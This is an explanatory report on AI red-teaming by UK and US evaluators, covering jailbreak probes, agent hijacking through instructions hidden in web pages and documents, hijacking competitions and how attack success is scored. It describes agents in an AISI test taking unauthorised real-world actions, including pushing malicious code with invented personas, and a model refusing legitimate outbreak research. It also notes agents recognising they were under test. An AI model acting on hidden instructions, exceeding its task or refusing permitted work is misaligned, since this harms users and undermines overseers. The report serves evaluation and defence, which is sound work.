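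Britain also depends on companies' goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share models and describe its access as under threat. AISI has done well without that power so far. In spring 2026, it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It also has much more government funding than its American counterpart, CAISI. AISI has £360 million, compared with about $10 million for CAISI in 2026, although the British figure may cover several years.

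One argument for keeping the arrangements voluntary is that a company that wants its safeguards tested will hand over prototypes and meet the testers every week, whereas a company under legal orders might provide the minimum and deal with the testers through its lawyers. But under a voluntary arrangement, a company can refuse access to the model that most needs testing or give testers too few days, and a testing body that fears losing access has a reason to soften its criticism.

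The American arrangements have kept changing since May. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. On 3 December, the White House published deadlines for the six companies that had signed its September accord. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies are to hire external auditors by 31 December and have minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The five testing agreements appear to remain in force.

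### Containing the test

A team that removes safeguards to get a baseline also removes some of what stops the model from doing damage during the test. AISI learned this in July 2026 during a hacking exercise on simulated networks. The AI agents worked inside a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them from AISI's other systems. AISI had given them open internet access because a human attacker would have it, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

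AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

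The agents reached the internet because AISI's own settings allowed it, not because they broke out of the sandbox. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of noticing it, but the activity had started three days earlier. The alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI was not monitoring the test itself. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task seem impossible to solve within the rules. That explains only part of the behaviour, because agents also broke the rules in runs where they had everything they needed.

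AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and made three changes before resuming most of its work, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026). It tightened control of internet access, which staff now have to justify each time. It introduced real-time monitoring that can block actions outside the task. When designing tests, staff now assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and they check beforehand that the task has a legitimate solution.

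Irregular, a private evaluator, reports in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it left internet access available by mistake and that some models then took offensive actions in the real world. A team should therefore test whether it can get out of its own sandbox before putting a model inside.

Stricter isolation can make the test environment obviously artificial, and an agent may then realise that it is being tested. In April 2026 AISI reported that, despite precautions, an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed part of the institute's research activity. Testers can reduce the problem by building convincing copies of websites and email accounts inside the sandbox. To test for sleeper agents, they should also add fake passwords and record all outgoing traffic. The record would then reveal an agent like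 the one in *SilentCall*, which sent credentials to an outsider while giving the user a normal reply, and no real credentials would leak.

### Whether to publish

The in-person round of the 2024 exercise ran for two days in October at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. The targets included Meta's Llama model, an avatar generator and a commercial AI security product. Participants found 139 new ways to get round the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* (2025), which draws on reporting by WIRED. Some persuaded Llama to explain how to join terrorist groups by asking in Russian or one of several Indian languages. Participants also found some of the risk categories in NIST's framework too vague to use.

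The government never published the report, as one participant confirmed in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025). Several people told WIRED that officials held it back to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. The evidence for this motive is weaker, because the sources were unnamed and NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment. A former NIST employee said that releasing such work had been very difficult under President Biden too. NIST (2025) did publish results from the wider pilot programme in November 2025, which suggests that public red-teaming is not too sensitive to report in some form.

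Governments have good reasons to keep some results secret. Publishing a working jailbreak shows other attackers how to use it, and companies may stop sharing details of their filters if governments publish them. Published tests can also become less useful, because a developer can train a model to pass them. Publishing a weakness in an open-weight model such as Llama exposes downloaded copies that the developer cannot update.

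But the people running those copies also need to know that the refusals fail in certain languages, so they can add their own filter. Other developers can check their products for the same weakness, and outside researchers can judge whether the test was any good. Without the report, the figure of 139 is hard to interpret. It covers several very different products and problems ranging from leaks of personal data to help with cyber-attacks, and it doesn't show how often each method worked.

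A testing body can avoid most of the conflict by publishing what it tested, with what access and effort, and how often the attacks succeeded, while withholding the attack inputs and giving the developer time to fix the weaknesses. Britain's AISI already publishes much of its work, and released its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. The United States has moved towards publishing less. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) reported in June that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. By November CAISI had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). A foreign ministry or an American hospital that wants to know how a model performed must now rely mainly on AISI or on the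 company selling the model.

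## Probing a model for jailbreaks

Testers search for jailbreaks with five main kinds of red-team probe: direct requests for forbidden material, fixed sets of published jailbreaks, long conversations led by experts, automated search, and public competitions. The same model can pass one kind of probe and fail another. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro blocked every direct request from the research group FAR.AI for help with weapons, cyber-attacks and terrorism. When FAR.AI added jailbreaks, low-skill attackers got past the safeguards 98–100% of the time, according to *Security Stress Test*.

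| Probe | Cost | Coverage | Can another team repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | Low, once someone has written and checked the questions | As many topics as the list contains | Yes, almost exactly |
| Published jailbreaks | Slightly higher | Many topics, but only known attacks | Yes, with the same set |
| Expert conversations | Days to months of specialists' time | A few topics in depth | Only roughly, because another expert would take a different path |
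| Automated search | Software to build, then a great many queries | Many variations on a few targets | The procedure, but not the exact attacks it finds |
| Public competition | Prizes, a platform and judges | Many attackers and methods, unevenly spread | Only by holding another one |

### Direct requests and published jailbreaks

A direct request asks for forbidden material without trying to trick the model. The tester counts how often the model complies, which gives a baseline for the other probes. If a model already answers 50% of the questions when asked directly, a jailbreak that raises the rate to 55% adds very little.

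Testers need to word their questions carefully. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes a private set of 30 requests for help with hacking. Each one states a malicious or unauthorised purpose, because a model might reasonably help with a vaguer request, since attackers and defenders do much of the same work.

A good test also includes harmless questions on sensitive subjects, since a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Excessive refusal can hinder legitimate work, as when Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak, according to The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*.

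Every test should start with direct requests, which testers can easily rerun after each update. But direct requests don't show how the model responds to people who disguise what they want, as real attackers have good reason to do.

Testers use a fixed set of published jailbreaks to imitate the least inventive of those attackers, someone who copies a method from the internet. They apply each jailbreak to the same questions and report the most effective one. Using the same set each time lets them compare many models, or check whether a developer has fixed a known fault. One of the attacks that worked on DeepSeek's V4-Pro was a public jailbreak developed for the previous model and used unchanged, so DeepSeek apparently had not fixed that fault.

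Testing a model with published jailbreaks is more informative when the model fails than when it passes. If a jailbreak works, anyone who finds it can use it. If none works, the safeguards may be strong, or the developer may have trained the model to recognise those attacks. The test set also goes out of date as attackers invent new methods, so testers should keep adding to it while retaining some old attacks for comparison.

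### Experts, automated search and competitions

An attacker can begin with innocent questions and move towards forbidden material so gradually that no single message looks alarming. A test made up of single questions would miss this kind of attack. The Next Web reports that researchers at the technology company Cisco got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on biological weapons within five turns of conversation, with success rates as high as 88%.

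Experts are good at probing a model through conversation because they can adapt to each reply and recognise wrong answers. But they are expensive, and a biologist may be a poor judge of malware. People also tend to reuse tricks that have worked before, so two experts with different habits will usually find more jailbreaks than one expert given twice the time. Testers should save expert probing for systems whose misuse could do the most harm, preferably before release. The time an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak is also a useful measurement.

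In automated search, a program replaces the expert. It writes a candidate attack, sends it to the model, scores the response and uses the score to choose what to try next. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated search technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. CAISI built its own search program to find attacks on AI agents. It runs the search five times and reports the median result, because luck affects how soon a search succeeds.

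The main weakness of automated search is its scoring. If the scoring program mistakes confident nonsense for a forbidden answer, the search will find attacks that produce nonsense, so a person has to check the results. A search also sends so many suspicious messages that an ordinary account would probably be banned, so it works best with the developer's cooperation or on an open-weight model. It suits testers who need to attack the same safeguard repeatedly, for example to find out whether a repair works against variations of the original attack.

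In a public competition, the organiser offers prizes to anyone who can break the model. Hundreds of people with different backgrounds will try methods a small team would never think of. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that competitions are particularly valuable for models that already resist known attacks, because testers can learn little more about them from a fixed set of attacks. But participants choose their own targets, so some weaknesses get thousands of attempts and others very few. An agency also can't invite strangers to extract real instructions for a nerve agent. Competitions therefore suit tasks with safe stand-ins, such as getting an AI agent to leak invented medical records.

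With a small budget, it makes sense to run the two cheap probes on every model and reserve experts or automated search for the important models that pass. A model that fails against published jailbreaks needs to be fixed before experts test it.

### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. To test for jailbreaks, CAISI combined overtly malicious requests with one common jailbreaking technique. DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

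A gap that large is probably not due to an unlucky choice of questions. But the result covers only one technique, and a model can respond to a request without giving a useful answer.

The way CAISI ran the models may also have widened the gap. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran them from their weights rather than through the companies' own services. That is possible for DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, which are open-weight. GPT-5 and Opus 4 are closed, so CAISI presumably reached them through a hosted service, which can have filters that a downloaded model lacks. The comparison is fair for a business deciding whether to run DeepSeek on its own servers, but it is less informative about DeepSeek's own app or about which company trains its models better.

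The announcement also had a political purpose. It quoted Lutnick, the commerce secretary, saying that the report showed "American AI dominates". CAISI's later work includes findings that favour a Chinese model, which gives some reassurance that its findings are not politically biased.

In July 2026 CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June. The test design was better than the one NIST had announced in 2025. CAISI tried 30 public jailbreaks and used the most effective one for each model, so a model could not do well just by resisting one famous attack. It also measured how much relevant detail each answer contained.

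GLM-5.2 refused most of the malicious hacking requests, even under the jailbreak that worked best against it. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. Testers should read a jailbroken model's answers as well as count its refusals, because an attack that makes the model comply can also make its answers worse. On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 complied less often than the other Chinese models in the test but much more often than the American ones.

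CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten practical tasks that required turning known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. The model never refused, although each task could run to 300 messages. CAISI concludes that the model's safeguards do not fully prevent it from helping with hacking when nobody states a malicious purpose. A test with only blunt questions would have rated the model well at refusing hacking requests and missed this more dangerous behaviour.

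This may explain a report that seems to contradict CAISI's result. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint said hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy GLM-5.2 was to jailbreak for hacking. The hackers may have been using newer attacks than CAISI's 30, or simply describing their work to the model without admitting to a crime. They could also have removed the refusals from a downloaded copy. CAISI accepts that its results measure only how easily someone can misuse the model through prompts, so they are a lower limit on how easy misuse is.

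According to the report, CAISI tested the American models' safeguards in the publicly available versions, with filters on. It tested the Chinese models without added filters, as someone who downloaded them would run them. CAISI switched the American filters off when measuring capability, so the jailbreak results and hacking scores for an American model come from two different versions of the product.

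The joint test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 that month used only the capability setting, and it found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that the American models ran with their filters off, so the test does not show whether the American products would have done better or worse on the same tasks.

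Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and the evidence on it is less favourable. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to bypass its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells Claude, so a repeat by a government laboratory would be useful. Their result also shows how quickly a test can become outdated, since CAISI's moderately favourable report on GLM-5.2 was about five weeks old when Z.ai released GLM-5.3.

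### GAO's covert test

In spring 2026, at the request of Senator Maggie Hassan, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO) used AI products that anyone could sign up for, with every safeguard in place, and tried to get help planning an attack. CAISI, by contrast, had used standard questions in its own computing environment.

Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) reports that GAO chose two scenarios after talking to experts: a homemade bomb intended to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid intended to cause economic harm. GAO used usage data to pick the four most popular platforms, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and randomly assigned each to one scenario.

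All four produced plans that GAO judged feasible, each in less than 12 hours. Two concerned bombs and two concerned the grid. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released to the public on 18 November 2026, describes plans that included specific targets, locations, times and methods.

GAO's prompts triggered the safeguards in all four cases, and the platforms refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts. The investigators then got round these obstacles with common techniques. A test that stopped at the first refusal would have missed this and recorded the safeguards as successful in all four cases. The results suggest that the platforms could recognise dangerous requests fairly well but could not stop a persistent user.

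GAO also checked whether the plans would work, which many jailbreak tests do not do. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that GAO staff did research, carried out surveillance and interviewed experts, including the commander of a large city's bomb squad. This makes the result more serious than a count of answers, because a chatbot can produce a confident-sounding plan that would fail at the first step, and only someone with the right knowledge can tell.

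The test shows that determined users could get past the full set of safeguards on four leading products within a day. One careful success per product is enough to show a legislator that this can happen, but not how often, because GAO ran the test only once on each platform. If its method worked half the time, it would still succeed on all four platforms in one out of every sixteen such studies. The four successes therefore suggest that the method works often, but they don't show whether it works nearly always or only a little more than half the time.

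Readers cannot use the results to rank the companies, because GAO did not disclose which platform produced which plan. Even with the names, a ranking would be unreliable, since two platforms had the bomb scenario and two had the grid scenario. A more detailed plan might reflect weaker safeguards or a kind of attack that is easier to describe.

The size of the danger is even harder to judge. GAO says that the information was not new, but that the platforms assembled within hours what would otherwise take weeks or months. Measuring the time saved would require a second group of similar people to make the same plans without AI, but all four of GAO's tests used AI. Researchers call this difference uplift, and NIST is asking for comments until 22 February 2027 on draft practices for measuring it. GAO also notes that the time needed depends on the topic and the user's experience, so a beginner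 might need much longer than its 12 hours. Even with a plan that an expert considers feasible, someone would still have to obtain the materials and carry it out without being caught.

The four companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the test. GAO shared its findings with them on request and removed details from the public report that might help someone copy its work. A second round that tried the same two scenarios on every platform, perhaps ten times each, would show whether the improvements had worked. It would take 80 attempts instead of four, which is a lot of investigators' time but reasonable for products with hundreds of millions of users.

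### How agent hijacking differs from a jailbreak

Agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection, is possible because the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of any email or web page all reach the model as one body of text. The model has to distinguish the instructions from text it is only meant to read.

Suppose the supermarket's cooking assistant can now buy ingredients. A customer asks it to compare two brands of flour, and one seller's page contains a hidden instruction to order forty sacks of salt. If it places the order, the seller has hijacked the assistant. The customer did nothing wrong and may not find out until the delivery arrives.

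A jailbreak usually asks for something the model should give to nobody, such as instructions for a weapon. But an attacker can also tell an agent to do something that would be fine if the customer wanted it, such as buying salt. Training a model to refuse dangerous subjects does little to prevent this, because the subject isn't dangerous. The agent has to notice that the instruction came from someone other than the customer. A filter that looks for talk of weapons would probably also miss it.

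To score a hijacking test, testers therefore need to record what the agent did, including purchases, messages and changes to files, because its written reply may look normal. They also need to give it a legitimate task, because an agent that ignored every email would pass the test without being useful.

NIST reports that in CAISI's 2025 comparison, agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. A buyer would need the underlying rates as well as the ratio, because 12 times a very small risk may still be small.

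### Old and new attacks in AgentDojo

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* shows most clearly how much the choice of attacks matters. The centre published it in January 2025, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. The experiment used AgentDojo, a public testing framework from the Swiss university ETH Zurich. AgentDojo puts an agent in one of four simulated settings: an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging program Slack. Each scenario gives the agent a legitimate task from a user and plants a malicious task in the data it will read. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task.

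CAISI tested agents running on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, which was then one of the best models at resisting AgentDojo's attacks. CAISI staff first spent several days fixing software faults in the framework that could have been counted as successful defences, and adding more serious malicious tasks, such as running an unknown program on the user's computer and sending all the user's cloud files to a stranger.

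The strongest of the old attacks succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and AISI then developed new attacks against this model. They developed the attacks on one random group of office tasks and measured them on a separate group, so the attacks could not succeed just by fitting the examples used to develop them. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The testers had designed the new attacks for the office setting, but the attacks also worked in the other three settings, which suggests that an attacker doesn't need to know a victim's system in detail.

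An agency that had run only the old attacks would have concluded that the agent resisted nearly nine in ten attacks, though its developers could have known about all of the attacks in that test. The 81% figure is nearly two years old and is weak evidence about current models, but an agency that uses only fixed attacks can still overestimate a model's resistance to new ones.

CAISI also looked at five malicious tasks separately. They ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to a long sequence in which the agent stole files, deleted the originals and sent a ransom demand. The average success rate was 57%, but the rate varied widely by task. Running a malicious program succeeded often and was serious, while large-scale data theft succeeded less often but was still serious enough to matter. An average weights a harmless email and a ransom demand equally, so a test report should give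 the rate for each task.

The testers then tried each attack 25 times, because a model can respond differently to the same input. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attack had a 57% chance of working on each try, at least one of its 25 tries would almost certainly have worked, and the average would have been close to 100%. Some attacks must therefore have failed nearly every time, while others worked within a few tries. The rate over many tries is more realistic for an attacker who can send the same email repeatedly at no cost.

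By July 2026, CAISI was routinely using both kinds of attack. It tested GLM-5.2 with 31 public hijacking attacks, choosing the best one for each model and situation, and none succeeded. It then used its automated search to develop attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than the other open-weight models, but not for as long as the closed American ones. The search covered only one malicious task, so it is weaker evidence about agents in general than it appears from the precise-looking curves.

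### The hijacking competitions

A few testers can try only a limited number of ideas in a few weeks. The security company Gray Swan has organised much larger tests with AISI's support. The first ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 and offered $171,800 in prizes. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated jobs, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly.

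Participants could attack an agent in conversation or hide instructions in the data it read. The direct attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time and the hidden ones 27.1%. Participants chose where to spend their effort, so the two groups of attacks were not matched. Still, the large difference suggests that an agent that resists hostile users may still be vulnerable to instructions hidden in documents.

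The organisers then collected 4,700 of the best attacks and ran them against 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. Most of the models broke their rules on nearly every task within 10 to 100 attempts. A competition can supply other testers with a new fixed set of attacks, but the set becomes less useful as soon as developers learn from it, so the organisers planned to keep theirs private.

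A second competition later in 2025 focused on hijacking. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models for $40,000 in prizes, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 41 scenarios covered agents that used tools such as email, agents that wrote code and agents that operated a computer through its screen.

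In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave the user a final reply that did not reveal the attack. A program usually checked for the action in the record of what the agent did, and another AI model scored the reply's concealment from 0 to 10. Users often read only the final reply, so a hidden attack is more dangerous than an obvious one. Because attacks had to be hidden, these rates are not comparable with the 27.1% from the earlier competition, which also had different models and rules.

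The rates could be higher or lower than those of real attacks. Participants saw the whole conversation in advance and knew which action they had to cause, which made the attacks easier because a real attacker would often lack this information. But the rate is an average over all participants, including beginners, and Dziemian and colleagues found that a small number of skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. A skilled attacker would probably succeed more often than average. Even a rate of 0.5% is worrying for a company whose agent reads thousands of emails from strangers.

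Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable, because the organisers hid the models' names and most models faced a similar number of attackers, between 130 and 160. They are still imperfect, because the organisers turned off extended reasoning for most models but left it on for three, including Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The number of successful attacks on each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, and participants showed no sign of running out of ideas. Some strategies worked across 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several companies. CAISI notes that attacks which beat the more robust models were likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. A tester with little time should therefore try attacks that have already worked on a strong model. An agency that runs agents from two suppliers shouldn't assume that an attack that works on one will fail on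 the other.

The organisers published their testing software and 95 attacks on the open-weight model Qwen, none of which had worked on a closed model. They gave each company the attacks on its own models and gave AISI and CAISI the full collection.

Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, with CAISI as a partner. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, also describes a three-week contest with large prizes for hijacking agents in the software that customers use. Earlier rounds tested models in simulated jobs, so they could not show whether a product's own permissions and confirmation steps would have stopped the attack, which is usually more useful for an agency to know before buying an agent.

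## Scoring the attacks, repairing the faults and testing again

A round of probing can leave testers with hundreds of thousands of transcripts. To compare a model with last year's version or with a rival, they have to reduce those transcripts to a few numbers. They mainly use five measures, each of which leaves something out.

| Measure | What it is | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | The share of attempts that produce the forbidden result | How much an attacker gains by trying again |
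| Success within *k* attempts | The share of forbidden requests that succeed at least once in *k* tries | Whether a real account would survive *k* tries without a ban |
| Expert time | The hours a skilled tester needs to find a universal jailbreak | The tester's luck, experience and inside knowledge |
| Cost to the attacker | The money needed to find a working jailbreak by a set method | Cheaper methods, and the near-zero cost of copying a jailbreak that someone has published |
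| Accuracy after the jailbreak | Correct answers from the jailbroken model, compared with the same model without safeguards | How hard the jailbreak was to find |

A low attack success rate can be falsely reassuring. In the spring 2025 competition, only 3.4% of the attempts counted by Gray Swan (2025) succeeded, but every model failed repeatedly.

Counting refusals can also overstate a jailbreak's success. Suppose a version of the supermarket's assistant without safeguards correctly answers 80 of 100 questions about secret recipes. A jailbreak gets the released assistant to answer 90 of the same 100 questions, but the strange prompt makes it less accurate, and only 40 answers are right. By a count of refusals, the jailbreak worked 90% of the time, but the customer got only half as many correct answers as the version without safeguards gives.

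Testers also need to record which model answered. When the filters on Claude Fable 5 detect a hacking request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Anthropic found that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tests. A tester who counted every answer as a success would sometimes be scoring the older model.

### What repeated attempts do to a success rate

Suppose each attempt has the same chance of success, *p*, and the attempts are independent, so that one result tells you nothing about the next. The chance that a single attempt fails is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *k* attempts fail is that number multiplied by itself *k* times. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

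1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each try has a 2% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent tries has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98^100) of getting through at least once. A company could truthfully advertise that its product blocks 98% of attacks, even though most attackers who tried 100 times would get through.

The formula is only a rough guide. Real attempts are not independent, partly because some requests are harder than others. Suppose half of the forbidden requests succeed 4% of the time and the other half never do. The average is still 2%, but after 100 tries on each request the attacker has answers to about 49% of them, rather than the 87% the formula gives.

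Attackers also learn from refusals, so someone who reads each one and changes the next prompt may have a better chance on the fiftieth try than on the first. But failed attempts can get an account banned. If the company bans the attacker after ten tries, the formula gives about an 18% chance of success, unless the attacker opens another account. It is safer to measure success over many tries directly, as CAISI did when it repeated each hijacking attack 25 times, and to report whether account bans were switched on.

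### When the grader is wrong

Tests can produce several hundred thousand answers, too many for people to read, so another AI model usually marks them. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how FAR.AI did this and how often its grader made mistakes. A small OpenAI model gave each answer three scores, for whether it complied, whether it was relevant to the request, and how many items it contained from a checklist of harmful details. An answer counted as a jailbreak only if it passed all three checks.

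The researchers then labelled 600 answers by hand. The grader wrongly flagged 2.3% of the answers that were not jailbreaks, but it missed 23.6% of the jailbreaks overall and 33% of those in biology.

These misses matter because FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal only if it works on more than 75% of the requests in a field. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that really worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and would not count as universal. In biology, even one that worked every time would score only about 67%. The misses probably aren't spread evenly, since ten attacks on an earlier model did pass the threshold in biology. But misses make models look safer than they are, so a test report should give both error rates for each field.

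The labellers were experienced red-teamers, not chemists or biologists. They judged whether an answer was specific enough for an expert to check, but did not establish that it was correct. FAR.AI's successful attacks therefore show that the safeguards failed, but some of the answers may be useless to an attacker.

### AISI's results up to December 2025

By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The answers these jailbreaks produced were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

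The progress was in how long the safeguards took to break. AISI tested two leading models, released six months apart, on biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first and more than 7 hours to break the second, roughly 40 times as long. The expert used a publicly known attack on the first model but needed a new one for the second, so the ratio compares looking up an attack with inventing one. A different expert might also have got quite different times. But the change would matter to an amateur, who can copy a public attack much more easily than invent one.

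Davies, whose team did this work, calls expert time "a pretty rough metric" and says the gains are patchy. One model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. A company can therefore truthfully report that its biology safeguards held for hours even if testers got other dangerous material from the same model within minutes. Results also varied among the latest models from different companies, with some taking about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about 5 hours.

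AISI found that more capable models resisted attacks only slightly better on average. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with how well they resisted attacks collected from the Gray Swan competition. The R² was 0.097, which means that differences in capability accounted for about 10% of the differences in robustness. AISI attributes most of the improvement in robustness to the effort that companies put into their defences. Greater capability can also help the attacker, for example when the model understands a language or code that a weaker filter cannot read.

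This comparison used models from 2025, but it is still a good reason not to assume that a new model is harder to jailbreak just because it scores higher on other tests.

### What the 2026 system cards report

Developers describe how they tested a new model in a document called a system card. The cards from 2026 suggest that AISI's attacks have continued to succeed, at least for hacking. The Decoder reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out in April. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks in which the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

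Before releasing GPT-5.6 in July, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The security vendor Penligent, citing the same card, reports that AISI still found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. The jailbroken model seemed to perform as well as usual on public tests of hacking skill. OpenAI reproduced the attacks AISI reported and took measures against them, but AISI expected further red-teaming to uncover similar ones.

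The card's own jailbreak score comes from a test OpenAI ran on the model without the full set of safeguards that protect the product, so it shows how well trained refusal holds up by itself. It isn't comparable to AISI's results, which are for the protected system. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has separate sections for fixed attacks and for attacks that develop over a conversation, which makes it easier to see what each score covers.

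Anthropic has started to report results by severity. The card for Fable 5.1 says that Anthropic found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak", which leaves open how many lesser ones exist. "Critical" is the top level of a draft scale for hacking jailbreaks that Anthropic published in summer 2026. The scale has five levels, from 0 to 4, and scores a jailbreak on four things:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
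- how many different attacks it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could find or obtain it

If a jailbreak gives an attacker nothing beyond what existing tools provide, it gets the lowest level regardless of its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before anyone else knew of it would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

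This is a sensible way to decide which jailbreaks need an urgent response. It is less suitable for tracking whether safeguards are improving, since a jailbreak's score can fall just because rival models have become better at hacking.

### FAR.AI's ranking by cost

In July 2026 FAR.AI ranked four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. Its researchers split known jailbreaks into 67 building blocks, most of them adapted from public sources. A program combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500 combinations. The researchers had 360 forbidden requests in five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. They first tried every attack on a few of these requests, then used all 360 only for the attacks that did well.

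| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The cost of finding a universal attack depends mainly on the cost of testing each attack and how many fail before one works. About one in 16 random attacks was universal against Grok 4.5. The true cost is unknown for the two models that resisted every attack, so the researchers calculated a minimum from the number of failures.

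The method is more useful for comparing models than for estimating what a real attack would cost. It assumes an attacker who has FAR.AI's software and combines techniques at random. Someone with experience would do much better, since 77% of the expert's combinations were universal against Grok 4.5, compared with 6% of the random ones. The estimate also leaves out the value of the attacker's time and the risk of getting caught.

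FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates one result by describing the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 as working in every field tested. The technical report requires success in only one of the five fields, and even the expert found no universal jailbreak for biology. The previous version, Grok 4.3, had ten in that field. In the other four, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more, so the improvement was as uneven as those AISI had seen.

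### Why the results disagree

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol a few days after its release, although AISI had found them in every earlier round of its own testing. Both results can be correct because the tests differed. FAR.AI used fixed attacks in ordinary conversations. It left out methods that adjust to the model's replies, such as AISI's Boundary Point Jailbreaking, because running them on hundreds of attacks would take too many resources. AISI's testers adapt their attacks, often have inside information about the safeguards, and tested the model on long tasks with tools. Before FAR.AI began testing, OpenAI had also dealt with the attacks AISI reported. The results suggest that low-effort combinations of known tricks no longer work on this model, but a skilled government team can still jailbreak it.

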